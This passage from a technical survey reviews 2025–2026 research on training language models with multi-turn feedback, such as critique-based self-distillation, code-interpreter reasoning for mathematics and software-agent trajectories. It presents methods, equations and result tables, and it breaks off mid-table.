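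Developers also reuse trajectories from RL in earlier training stages. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes using trajectories from later RL as cold-start data, and the AliceAI developers put trajectories from their own RL runs into pretraining. When a model improves through SFT on such trajectories, the gain comes from multi-turn data, but producing that data required training an earlier model with RL.

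## Methods that use feedback in training to improve the first answer

When Song and colleagues ran ordinary multi-turn RL in early 2026, the model's second answers improved, but its first answers were usually about as good as after single-turn RL. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the model solved 35.2 per cent of problems on the first attempt, against 37.3 per cent after single-turn RL. Many users need a good first answer and won't be there to comment on a bad one. Several methods from 2026 therefore use feedback only during training and change the loss to improve first answers.

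### Turning second answers into first answers

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B over two turns. After the first turn, a much larger judge model, Qwen3 235B, critiqued the answer, so none of the feedback came from running code.

Their first method, RLTF-SD, takes the second answer and trains the model to give it in reply to the original prompt, without the critique. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce what it writes when it has extra information. Suppose the model makes $N$ attempts at a prompt $x_0$. Let $y_1^i$ be the second answer in attempt $i$, $r_i$ its reward, and $\bar r_{\text{first}}$ the average reward of the $N$ first answers. The added loss is

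$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r_i - \bar r_{\text{first}}\big]\log\pi(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

The bracket sets the weight of each second answer. Multi-turn GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second answers, which stops working when good critiques make nearly all of them correct. Suppose that 20 per cent of first answers and 95 per cent of second answers are correct. In a group of eight, all the second answers are correct with probability $0.95^8$, or 66 per cent, and every weight is then zero. If 99 per cent of second answers are correct, this happens in 92 per cent of groups. The model would learn almost nothing, even though 80 per cent of its first answers are still wrong. Subtracting the average reward of the first answers instead gives each correct second answer a weight of 0.8, which shrinks only as the first answers improve.

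After seeing the critique, the model may write a second answer that it would almost never give otherwise. The exact correction for this multiplies each answer's weight by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ also contains the first answer and the critique. Over a long answer this ratio can become extreme. If each of 400 tokens is 2 per cent less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.0003, and a few unusual answers dominate the update. Song and colleagues left the correction out, accepting some bias, and got more stable training and better results.

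Their second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique $c_h$ of each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h} \log \pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big]$$

A failed attempt earns no reward, but it comes with a paragraph of feedback about what went wrong, and the model can learn from every token of it. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, training on reward alone takes on the order of a thousand attempts to get a reliable direction for the update. Training on the feedback resembles training on terminal output instead of masking it. It doesn't show the model a corrected answer, so the model can improve its answers only indirectly, by learning to recognise mistakes.

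The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct. DAPO and DeepMath are the collections of mathematics problems used for training.

| Test | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
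| MATH 500, after DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH 500, after DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, after DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, after DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Binary Matrix is a large exception to the finding about ordinary multi-turn RL. Before training, the model solved only one in a thousand Binary Matrix problems, so under single-turn GRPO nearly every group of attempts would have contained only wrong answers at the start. Critiques probably helped the model find its first correct answers, and what it learned this way carried over to first attempts.

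RLTF produces large gains on the puzzles and modest ones in mathematics, at 2 to 8 points on MATH 500. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training problems resemble the test problems. A critique of one puzzle can correct a mistake that the model repeats on all the others, such as declaring every problem impossible. The judge has about thirty times as many parameters as the model it critiques, so some of the improvement may also come from the judge's knowledge of the subject.

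### Rereading an attempt with the error in view

Programming offers feedback without a judge. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the method is SDPO, which works in four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for a problem, and each runs on the public tests.
2. For each program, the researchers build a second prompt that adds a correct program from the same group, if there is one, or otherwise the error output.
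3. The model rereads its original program after this second prompt, and they record the probabilities it now gives to each possible next token.
4. They train the model to give those probabilities when it sees only the problem.

No second program is written at any point. With $f$ for the added information, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

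The stopgrad operator keeps the better-informed version, called the self-teacher, fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

In one of their examples, the model has to list the numbers from 1 to $n$ and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model recalculates the probabilities of its program's tokens with this feedback in context, it gives a lower probability to the part that adds 1. If the probability of a token in that part fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage would be $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$, while tokens unaffected by the feedback would get about zero. GRPO would penalise every token in the program equally.

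Hübotter and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Accuracy rose from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent with SDPO and to 41.2 per cent with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many programs. SFT on the self-teacher's correct programs used the same feedback but reached 42.7 per cent, about six points below SDPO, and needed twice as many programs for the same number of steps.

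An ablation separates error messages from correct programs. The figures are percentages, and training stopped after 60 steps.

| What the self-teacher reads | Self-teacher before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Correct program from the same group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error messages alone left the model slightly below the 41.2 per cent that GRPO reached after 80 steps. Adding them to correct programs raised the score by 5.7 points. The standard prompt includes the error output only when no program in the group is correct, and GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. Execution feedback therefore seems to have helped mainly on problems the model could not yet solve.

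Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that Qwen3 8B almost never solved and ran SDPO on each one separately, so that the model trained on its own failures until it found a solution. SDPO succeeded within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent attempts and 35.6 per cent for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The model had no correct program to copy before its first success, so the error messages must have provided much of the guidance.

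However, the main comparison provides little evidence about performance on new problems, because the training and validation problems appear to be the same 131. The public tests are also a random half of the private ones. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is still a fair measure of how fast each method learns a given set of problems.

### Later failures of self-distillation

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), a reproduction from October, tested SDPO on new programming problems, and the gains disappeared. SDPO had overfitted to its training problems, its solutions had become less varied, and its accuracy on other problems had fallen. Policy-gradient RL, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, did generalise with the same test-based reward. SDPO's gains on science questions and tool use also did not carry over to other domains.

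The reproduction also found that SDPO's updates do not point in the same direction as those of policy-gradient RL. This is a problem for the theory behind SDPO, which treats the self-teacher's predictions as an estimate of what would raise the reward. These failures may not apply to RLTF-SD, because its loss includes a term for whether an answer is correct and SDPO's does not.

On long mathematics problems, SDPO often made models worse even during training. *STEPS* (2026) reports more than twelve configurations of SDPO and a related method on two sizes of Qwen3. Validation accuracy fell, and within 150 to 200 steps the answers became shorter and token choices more random. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the score of Qwen3 8B Base dropped to zero within 20 steps.

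*Rebellious Student* attributes the problem to the loss of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come before a model checks its work, and cites *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) on their importance. A self-teacher that can see a correct solution doesn't need to express doubt. A model that learns to imitate its confident answers without seeing the solution may stop checking when it still needs to. This plausibly explains the shorter answers in *STEPS*, but it fits the base model less well, because that model's answers became much longer as its score collapsed.

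Hübotter and colleagues presented shorter answers as an advantage. In their example, a model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens on a chemistry question, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got it wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Both observations can be right, because much of the hesitation on a multiple-choice question may be wasted, while in a long calculation there are many more chances to catch a real mistake.

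*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that the model often did better with feedback in its prompt, but training did not reliably carry this improvement over to answers given without feedback. The model's accuracy rose early in training and then fell, and it settled into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. A weak self-teacher could also cause failures, but it was not the main problem in this case.

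### Feedback only where every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback with a reward, and uses feedback only on problems where ordinary GRPO has no signal. The model first gives eight answers to a mathematics problem. If some are correct and some wrong, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o describes the main mistake and suggests a fix without giving the answer, and the model uses this comment to write eight new answers. This feedback step can happen up to twice.

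If the comment raises the success rate on a problem from 5 to 30 per cent, the share of groups with at least one correct answer rises from about a third to 94 per cent. GRPO can then learn from the new group, unless all eight new answers are correct. For that case Li and colleagues add a loss that compares a correct new answer $y^+$ with a wrong earlier one $y^-$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+;c') - s(y^-;c) - \gamma\,]\big), \qquad s(y;c) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}$$

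This is close to DPO, except that the two answers follow different prompts, $c$ and $c'$, and only $c'$ includes the latest comment. The constant $\tau$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets the required margin. Unlike RLTF-SD, MulFeRL never trains the model to give the corrected answer without the comment, so any gain in first answers has to carry over from training with comments.

The table shows such a gain in first-answer accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general reasoning, none of which provided feedback. Li and colleagues also reran SDPO and RLTF-FM.

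| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, commenting on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 50.3 | |
| GRPO, no feedback | 39.6 | 61.2 | |
| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 | 60.1 |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1 | 62.8 | 59.7 |
| Imitating GPT-4o | 44.1 | 66.2 | |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 | 65.6 |

SDPO and RLTF-FM did about as well as GRPO, and slightly worse when Qwen3 4B wrote the feedback itself. This suggests that the judge's knowledge contributed to the RLTF results. The rerun is weaker evidence against SDPO, because the self-teacher's prompt contained no correct solutions and included the original attempt, which had lowered accuracy in the original experiments.

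MulFeRL also benefits from GPT-4o's knowledge. Training on GPT-4o's answers, with roughly the same spending on GPT-4o, produced about 70 per cent of MulFeRL's gain over GRPO. But MulFeRL still beat GRPO by 4.4 points when Qwen3 4B generated the feedback on its own failed answers, so most of the gain does not depend on a stronger model.

Part of the remaining gain could come from extra sampling, since MulFeRL can sample 24 answers to a hard problem while GRPO samples eight. Li and colleagues varied the limit on feedback turns in training from zero to five. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few turns and then levelled off, while the time per training step kept growing. With zero feedback turns, the method reduces to single-turn GRPO, and the two models scored 39.6 and 61.3 per cent.

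Another set of their experiments helps separate the effect of the extra answers from that of the comments' content. The models are trained differently, but each gets one retry after being told only whether its answer was right.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.4 | 62.7 |
| MulFeRL with "right" or "wrong" as feedback | 43.1 | 64.4 |
| MulFeRL with full comments | 47.3 | 69.1 |

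Regenerating answers after receiving only a verdict raised accuracy by about 1.7 points, and replacing the verdict with comments raised it by another 4 to 5 points. By this measure, the content of the feedback mattered more than the extra attempts. The measure allows a retry, however, so it doesn't purely reflect the accuracy of first answers.

### Training on one turn of a trajectory

A simpler option is to choose which turns contribute to the loss. In SFT, *MusaCoder* trains only on the last turn of each trajectory. It keeps the earlier programs and error messages as context, so the model sees failures without learning to write them, and deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. *MusaCoder* does not report results without this mask, but Gehring and colleagues found a slight advantage for training only on final programs.

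Training a model to write a good program after a history of errors still teaches it to repair. For Eurus, Yuan and colleagues dropped the history, so the final action became a direct answer to the problem. Ren and colleagues kept the trajectory but added a final turn that answers the original question directly.

In multi-turn RL, *MusaCoder* does the reverse and trains only on the first turn. The model may revise its program twice, but the revisions only affect the reward. If $s_k$ is the score of the program in turn $k$, the reward is

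$$R = 0.75\,s_1 + 0.25\,\max_k s_k + b$$

where $b$ is a bonus for succeeding within two turns. A program that doesn't compile scores −1, and a correct one scores at least 1. Leaving out the bonus, a failed first program earns −0.5 if the model later repairs it and −1 if it doesn't. Single-turn RL would treat the two failures alike. Here the model learns to prefer the one that was easier to fix, which is often the one closer to being right.

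The developers tested the 27B model on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors. The average success rate of a single answer was 88.6 per cent with this reward and 83.5 per cent without it. The test gives no feedback, so both rates are for first answers.

Late in training, *MusaCoder* also turns some problems on which every attempt failed into repair tasks, with a failed program and its error message in the prompt. The model trains on its whole answer to each repair task. Removing these tasks lowered single-answer accuracy from 88.6 to 83.2 per cent. Practice at repairing programs therefore improved first answers, although the repair tasks also gave the model more training on hard problems.

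### Whether these are gains from multi-turn data

In an ablation of both multi-turn GRPO and RLTF-SD, Song and colleagues replaced the judge's critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves, this made little difference to first answers under multi-turn GRPO, but under RLTF-SD, first answers were much better when the model trained with the critiques.

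Both the multi-turn data and the algorithm deserve credit for such a gain. The same kind of interaction did little for first answers on most tests until the loss changed, and RLTF-SD needed informative critiques to work well. SDPO learns from feedback but is hardly multi-turn, since the model makes one attempt without revising it, and the message about that attempt appears only in the self-teacher's prompt.

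MusaCoder's repair tasks are better evidence for multi-turn data with execution feedback. Each task contains a real failed program and its error message, the model trains on the repair with ordinary RL, and it improves on a test without feedback. In a stricter comparison, the model would get the same number of extra attempts at those problems without seeing the failed program or the error. The missing experiment for RLTF-SD is on programming, with an interpreter instead of the judge and test problems that the model has not trained on.

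## Training with a code interpreter on mathematics

A model can run short programs while it works on a mathematics problem and use their output in its next steps. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning. The trajectories have several turns with execution feedback, as in code repair, but most of the feedback consists of intermediate results. In code repair, the model starts from a finished answer that has failed.

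Suppose the task is to find the remainder on dividing the Fibonacci number $F_n$ by 7, where $n = 10^{100} + 10$. No program could reach that number by adding its way up one term at a time. The model first reasons that each remainder depends only on the previous two. Since only 49 pairs are possible, the remainders must eventually repeat. It then writes a program to find the length of the cycle:

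```python
a, b, k = 1, 1, 1
while (a, b) != (0, 1):
    a, b, k = b, (a + b) % 7, k + 1
print(k)
```

The interpreter returns 16. Since 16 divides $10^{100}$, the model concludes that $F_n$ leaves the same remainder as $F_{10} = 55$, namely 6. The interpreter supplied a number the model needed, without a failed answer first. If the program had crashed, the model would have read the error and rewritten the program, so these trajectories can also contain repairs.

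### ToRA and the first training sets

In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 16,000 trajectories of this kind for problems from GSM8K and MATH. They then trained Llama 2 and Code Llama models with SFT on the text and programs, masking the interpreter's output.

They also trained Llama 2 on equal amounts of MATH data in three formats. Accuracy was 29.0 points higher with interleaved trajectories than with written reasoning alone, and 6.7 points higher than with programs alone. Only models trained on the two formats that contain programs could use the interpreter during testing, so most of the 29-point gain came from being able to run a program at all.

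The 6.7 points are not clear evidence for repeated feedback either, because the ToRA models averaged only 1.02 rounds of tool use per problem. They usually wrote one program, read its output and answered. The text they wrote before and after the program probably accounts for most of the advantage over programs alone.

Gou and colleagues also reused failed trajectories. They kept the beginning of each and had a 34B model complete it correctly, much as Lauffer and colleagues later did for software agents. Adding these corrected trajectories and the models' own successful ones to the training data raised accuracy on MATH by 4.0 points on average.

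### Reinforcement learning with and without an interpreter

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct with PPO after SFT on stitched trajectories. During RL, a sandbox ran each program as soon as the model finished writing it, and the model read the output or error before continuing. The reward depended only on the final answer. The text-only baseline had its own SFT stage and trained for 1,080 steps, compared with 400 for the model with the interpreter.

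*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to base models without SFT first. The table shows accuracy on AIME. Only the models in the last column could use the interpreter during the test.

| Study and starting model | Test | Untrained | Text-only RL | RL with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | AIME 2025 | no result | 36.7 | 49.3 |
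| Xue and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 22.1 | 50.5 |
| Xue and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 50.0 | 59.9 |

The lead over text-only RL ranges from 10 to 28 points. It is smallest in the last row, where the text-only score comes from another group's well-tuned training run. That run scored 50.0 per cent, ten points more than Feng and colleagues' own text-only baseline. The two runs started from different versions of Qwen2.5 32B, but a stronger baseline might well have reduced the 27-point lead in the first row.

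The models had to learn to use the interpreter to make these gains. When Xue and colleagues let the untrained 7B model use one, its score on MATH 500 fell from 51.9 to 18.0 per cent. Feng and colleagues' model scored 40.9 per cent on AIME 2024 with the interpreter after SFT, and RL added another 26 points. Neither study tested its tool-trained models without the interpreter, so the results don't show whether the models also got better at reasoning in text.

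The number of turns had a less consistent effect. When Xue and colleagues trained models with a limit of one, five or ten turns, higher limits improved scores on MATH 500 but had no clear benefit on AIME 2024. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), RL improved accuracy on a number puzzle while the average number of working program calls rose from below one to about one per attempt. This suggests that one well-chosen program can provide much of the benefit.

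In the most thorough of the 2026 studies, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained much stronger models, Qwen3 models that already reason at length. Giving these models an interpreter initially lowered their scores, even though they almost never used it. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the 4B model fell from 54.3 to 50.3 per cent and the 30B model from 66.0 to 58.0.

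Cheng and colleagues compared two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, using 16,000 trajectories from each. GPT-OSS-120B wrote many short programs that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained ones. The 4B student trained on the short programs was more accurate, made 29.3 interpreter calls per problem instead of 1.2, and used about half as many tokens. Frequent interaction seems to make better training data, as *ASTER* also found, but the two teachers may differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

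After SFT and RL, the 4B model solved 96.7 per cent of AIME 2025 problems with the interpreter, compared with 82.5 per cent for the original model without it. The 30B model improved from 88.8 to 99.2 per cent on the same comparison. Cheng and colleagues don't report results for text-only RL starting from the same models, so it is unclear from their study how much of the improvement required the interpreter.

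### Why training becomes unstable

Adding turns can also ruin training. With plain multi-turn RL, Xue and colleagues' 7B model never scored above 20.8 per cent on AIME 2024 in 1,000 updates, slightly below the text-only baseline. The same model trained smoothly when it could write only one program. In an earlier report, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) list other projects with the same problem, including Kevin, a model that writes GPU code, which began to produce repetitive or meaningless text after 35 to 40 steps.

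Xue and colleagues trace the instability to the interpreter's output, which is often unlike anything the model would write. The model reads this output even when it is masked from the loss, and its next tokens become more erratic. Those tokens become part of the next turn's prompt, so the problem grows. In one of their trajectories, the model's tokens had high probabilities in the first turn. Some had low probabilities in the second and third turns, and the fourth turn was nonsense.

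Unlikely tokens produce large updates. Let $c$ be the token that the model sampled, $P(j)$ the probability it gives to token $j$, and $\hat A$ the advantage. The size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores is proportional to

$$\rho\,|\hat A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. If $P(c)$ is 0.9 and many other tokens share the rest, the square root is about 0.1. If $P(c)$ is 0.001 and the model gives another token a probability of 0.95, it is about 1.4, or 14 times as large.

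The ratio $\rho$ can do more damage. PPO and GRPO normally limit its effect, but not when an attempt has failed and one of its tokens has since become more likely. If that token's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, $\rho$ multiplies the gradient by 100.

Credit assignment is also a problem. A trajectory may contain three sensible turns before failing in the fourth, but its single negative reward penalises every turn. The model then learns to answer in fewer turns.

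SimpleTIR addresses both problems by leaving out of the update any trajectory with a void turn, which is a turn that contains neither a complete program nor a final answer. This raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.8 to 50.5 per cent. Stopping the model at a void turn but still training on the trajectory gave only 26.1 per cent. Masking the least likely tokens gave 23.3 per cent, and masking the tokens with the highest $\rho$ gave 26.3 per cent.

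Void turns are a symptom of the drift, and Xue and colleagues caution that the rule may not suit other kinds of task. Other researchers have found the rule useful in mathematics, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to every RL method it compares.

Cheng and colleagues found that fresh data also matters. Their training collapsed when they split each batch of attempts into four successive updates, because the model had changed by the later ones. Training was much more stable when they used each batch for a single update. The formula helps explain why, because $\rho$ stays close to 1 when the model has not changed since it wrote the attempts.

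The amount of SFT before RL also affected stability. Cheng and colleagues started RL for the 30B model after one, eight and 16 passes over the SFT data, and only the run that started after eight remained stable. After one pass, the model called the interpreter often but unproductively, and RL reinforced the habit. After 16, the model was more accurate than after eight, but it had begun to copy quirks of its teacher. The token probabilities computed by the software that generated its attempts and the software that trained it also differed about five times as much as after eight passes.

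### Whether a tool makes new solutions reachable

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that an interpreter does more than make a model reliable. They start from an earlier result that RL on text can only change how often a model gives solutions it could already produce. If a correct solution has zero probability before training, the model never samples it and so can't earn a reward for it.

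Their proof uses an idealised function that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each input. A model with access to the function can look the string up, while a model without access has to guess it. For a solution $y^*$ that contains the string,

$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = 2^{-m}\, p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x)$$

With 20 bits, the solution is about a million times less likely without the tool. Whatever minimum probability a solution needs to count as reachable, its probability with text alone falls below that minimum if the string is long enough.

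Mathematics problems are different because a model can work through any calculation in writing if it has enough space. Lin and Xu therefore also argue that a program can be much shorter than the written calculation. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program, but checking each number in text takes at least ten million tokens. Under any token limit, some calculations are too long to write out but short enough to program.

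This is convincing for a fixed method of calculation, but it may be possible to solve a problem another way. Lin and Xu count two solutions as equivalent only if they use the same core algorithm. A model that cannot add the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one in text can still use the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Competition problems usually have short solutions that can be worked out by hand, so the theorem doesn't establish how many of them can be solved only with a tool.

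The argument also assumes that a model loses nothing by having an interpreter, because it can always ignore the tool. This is true in principle, but Cheng and colleagues' models got worse when they had access to an interpreter and ignored it. The proof also shows only that text solutions keep a probability above zero, which may still be below the minimum that counts as reachable.

Lin and Xu tested their claim with Qwen3 8B, allowing 16,384 tokens per answer. Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 difficult competition problems. All figures are percentages.

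| Test | Text: one attempt | Interpreter: one attempt | Text: 256 attempts | Interpreter: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

If the interpreter only made the model more reliable, the text-only model should catch up given enough attempts. On AIME, the gap shrinks to two or three problems, but on Omni-MATH-512 it hardly shrinks. There, 15.4 per cent of the problems were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8 per cent only by the text-only model. This is the best evidence for the view that the interpreter does more than improve reliability.

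But the model with the interpreter had been trained with RL, and the text-only model in this comparison had not. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with RL, which would have been a fairer comparison. This matters most for the most abstract problems, where a program can do little. The tool-trained model still led by about 9 points on those problems, which the argument about long calculations gives no reason to expect. It may have used code to explore examples, or RL may have improved its reasoning generally.

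Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on how much calculation a task requires. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that a model that kept its earlier program and output but could no longer run code gained little from the chance to reflect and revise, so execution itself was essential. By contrast, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that many tool calls by agents that work with images only confirmed an answer or addressed problems that models could already solve without tools. A text-only model trained on data from the same sources matched or beat the tool-using agents on several tests, including some in mathematics.

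### More correct answers, weaker written reasoning

A model can also use an interpreter to find an answer without explaining why the answer is right. For example, if a problem asks for the smallest value of an expression, a program can search many cases and print the smallest value it finds, but a full solution needs a proof that no other case gives a smaller one.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without an interpreter. GPT-5 then compared the reasoning in pairs of solutions with correct final answers, one written with the interpreter and one without. A figure below 50 in the last column means GPT-5 more often preferred the solution written without the interpreter.

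| Model | Correct without interpreter (%) | Correct with interpreter (%) | Tool solution preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

Average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent with the tool, but GPT-5 preferred the reasoning in the tool solutions only 47.6 per cent of the time. The tool solutions also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8 against 46.2 per cent). However, accuracy rose most for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the only two models whose tool solutions GPT-5 preferred. Four other models became more accurate, by at most 4.4 points, but GPT-5 preferred their solutions without the tool.

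Reasoning looked worse in solutions with more tool calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues see this as a sign that models replace reasoning with computation, but harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to explain well. They found more direct evidence by manually checking solutions that their measures had flagged as high-risk. About 55 per cent of these replaced reasoning with computation.

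These results concern access to a tool during the test, not the effect of training with one. But a reward for the final answer alone, like the one in ReTool, does not encourage a model to write a proof when a search is enough to find the answer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues instead used DPO to favour solutions in which code supports the argument. This improved both the reasoning and the accuracy, although accuracy rose by only 0.6 points over the same model with the tool before DPO.

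### Removing the interpreter

If training with an interpreter improves reasoning generally, some of the gain should remain when the interpreter is removed. Cheng and colleagues tested this. After SFT on tool trajectories alone, the 4B model's accuracy on BeyondAIME without the tool fell from 54.3 to 34.1 per cent, and 44 per cent of its answers reached the token limit. The model kept writing programs with no interpreter to run them, made up their output, and used that output as evidence. In one case it repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it reached the limit.

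Mixing text-only solutions into the SFT data brought accuracy back up to 49.0 per cent and barely reduced performance with the tool. RL then used every problem in two versions, one with the interpreter and one without. The table compares the final models with the originals. HMMT is a student competition, and IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers.

| Model and test condition | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench |
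|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B original, no interpreter | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| 4B trained, no interpreter | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| 4B trained, interpreter | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| 30B original, no interpreter | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| 30B trained, no interpreter | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| 30B trained, interpreter | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 |

Most of the improvement disappears when the models are tested without the interpreter. On BeyondAIME, the 4B model gained 17.0 points with the tool and 4.2 without it, and the 30B model gained 16.6 and 5.1. The smaller gains may come entirely from the ordinary text-only problems that made up half of the RL data. Training on those problems alone would show whether practice with the interpreter added anything.

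A model can at least learn to use tools without losing its other skills. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), two models scored about the same on GSM8K without tools after tool training as before it (91.4 against 91.6 per cent, and 85.6 against 85.3). But GSM8K is easy for such models, so it leaves little room for improvement.

Research on models that inspect images with tools offers weak evidence of a lasting benefit. In *Tool-to-Self* (2026), the gap between accuracy with and without tools peaked at 6.4 points during RL and then fell to 3.6, which suggests that the model learned to do part of the tool's work itself. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent used tools early in training and later stopped using them. It finished 1.1 points ahead of an otherwise identical agent that never had tools, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

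## Evidence from the training of software agents

In the mathematics experiments, the model could read the whole problem at the start. A software agent starts with a description of a bug and a repository of perhaps thousands of files, and it has to find the relevant code itself. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical routine in which the agent explores the repository, writes a script that reproduces the error, edits the code, reruns the script and tests unusual cases. The agent can return to an earlier step at any time and decides when to stop. Hidden tests then check whether its patch works.

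In RLEF, the training system ran every program and gave the model the result. An agent sees a test result only if it runs a test, which it often has to write first. Whether it runs one depends partly on its training data. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained one model on trajectories in which the task description came with a failing test, and another on trajectories with ordinary descriptions. The first tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 evaluation runs and the second in 379. Their success rates, 7.3 and 7.7 per cent, were too close to show whether trying to reproduce the bug more often made a difference.

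Agent trajectories are also long. Those in an early dataset, SWE-Gym, average 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, and Meta's Code World Model could take up to 128 turns during RL. But agent datasets can also include single-turn examples. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a collection of 859,000 trajectories, of which about a third have more than 20 model outputs and 17 per cent have only one.

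### More trajectories, better agents

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 real tasks from 11 Python projects. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned smaller models on the 491 successful trajectories. SWE-smith made tasks cheaper to create by inserting bugs into working code and keeping the bugs that broke a test. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated most of the trajectories.

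*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) went further, with about 71,000 trajectories. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source | Trajectories | Model trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| Yang, Lieret and colleagues | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.8 | 40.2 |
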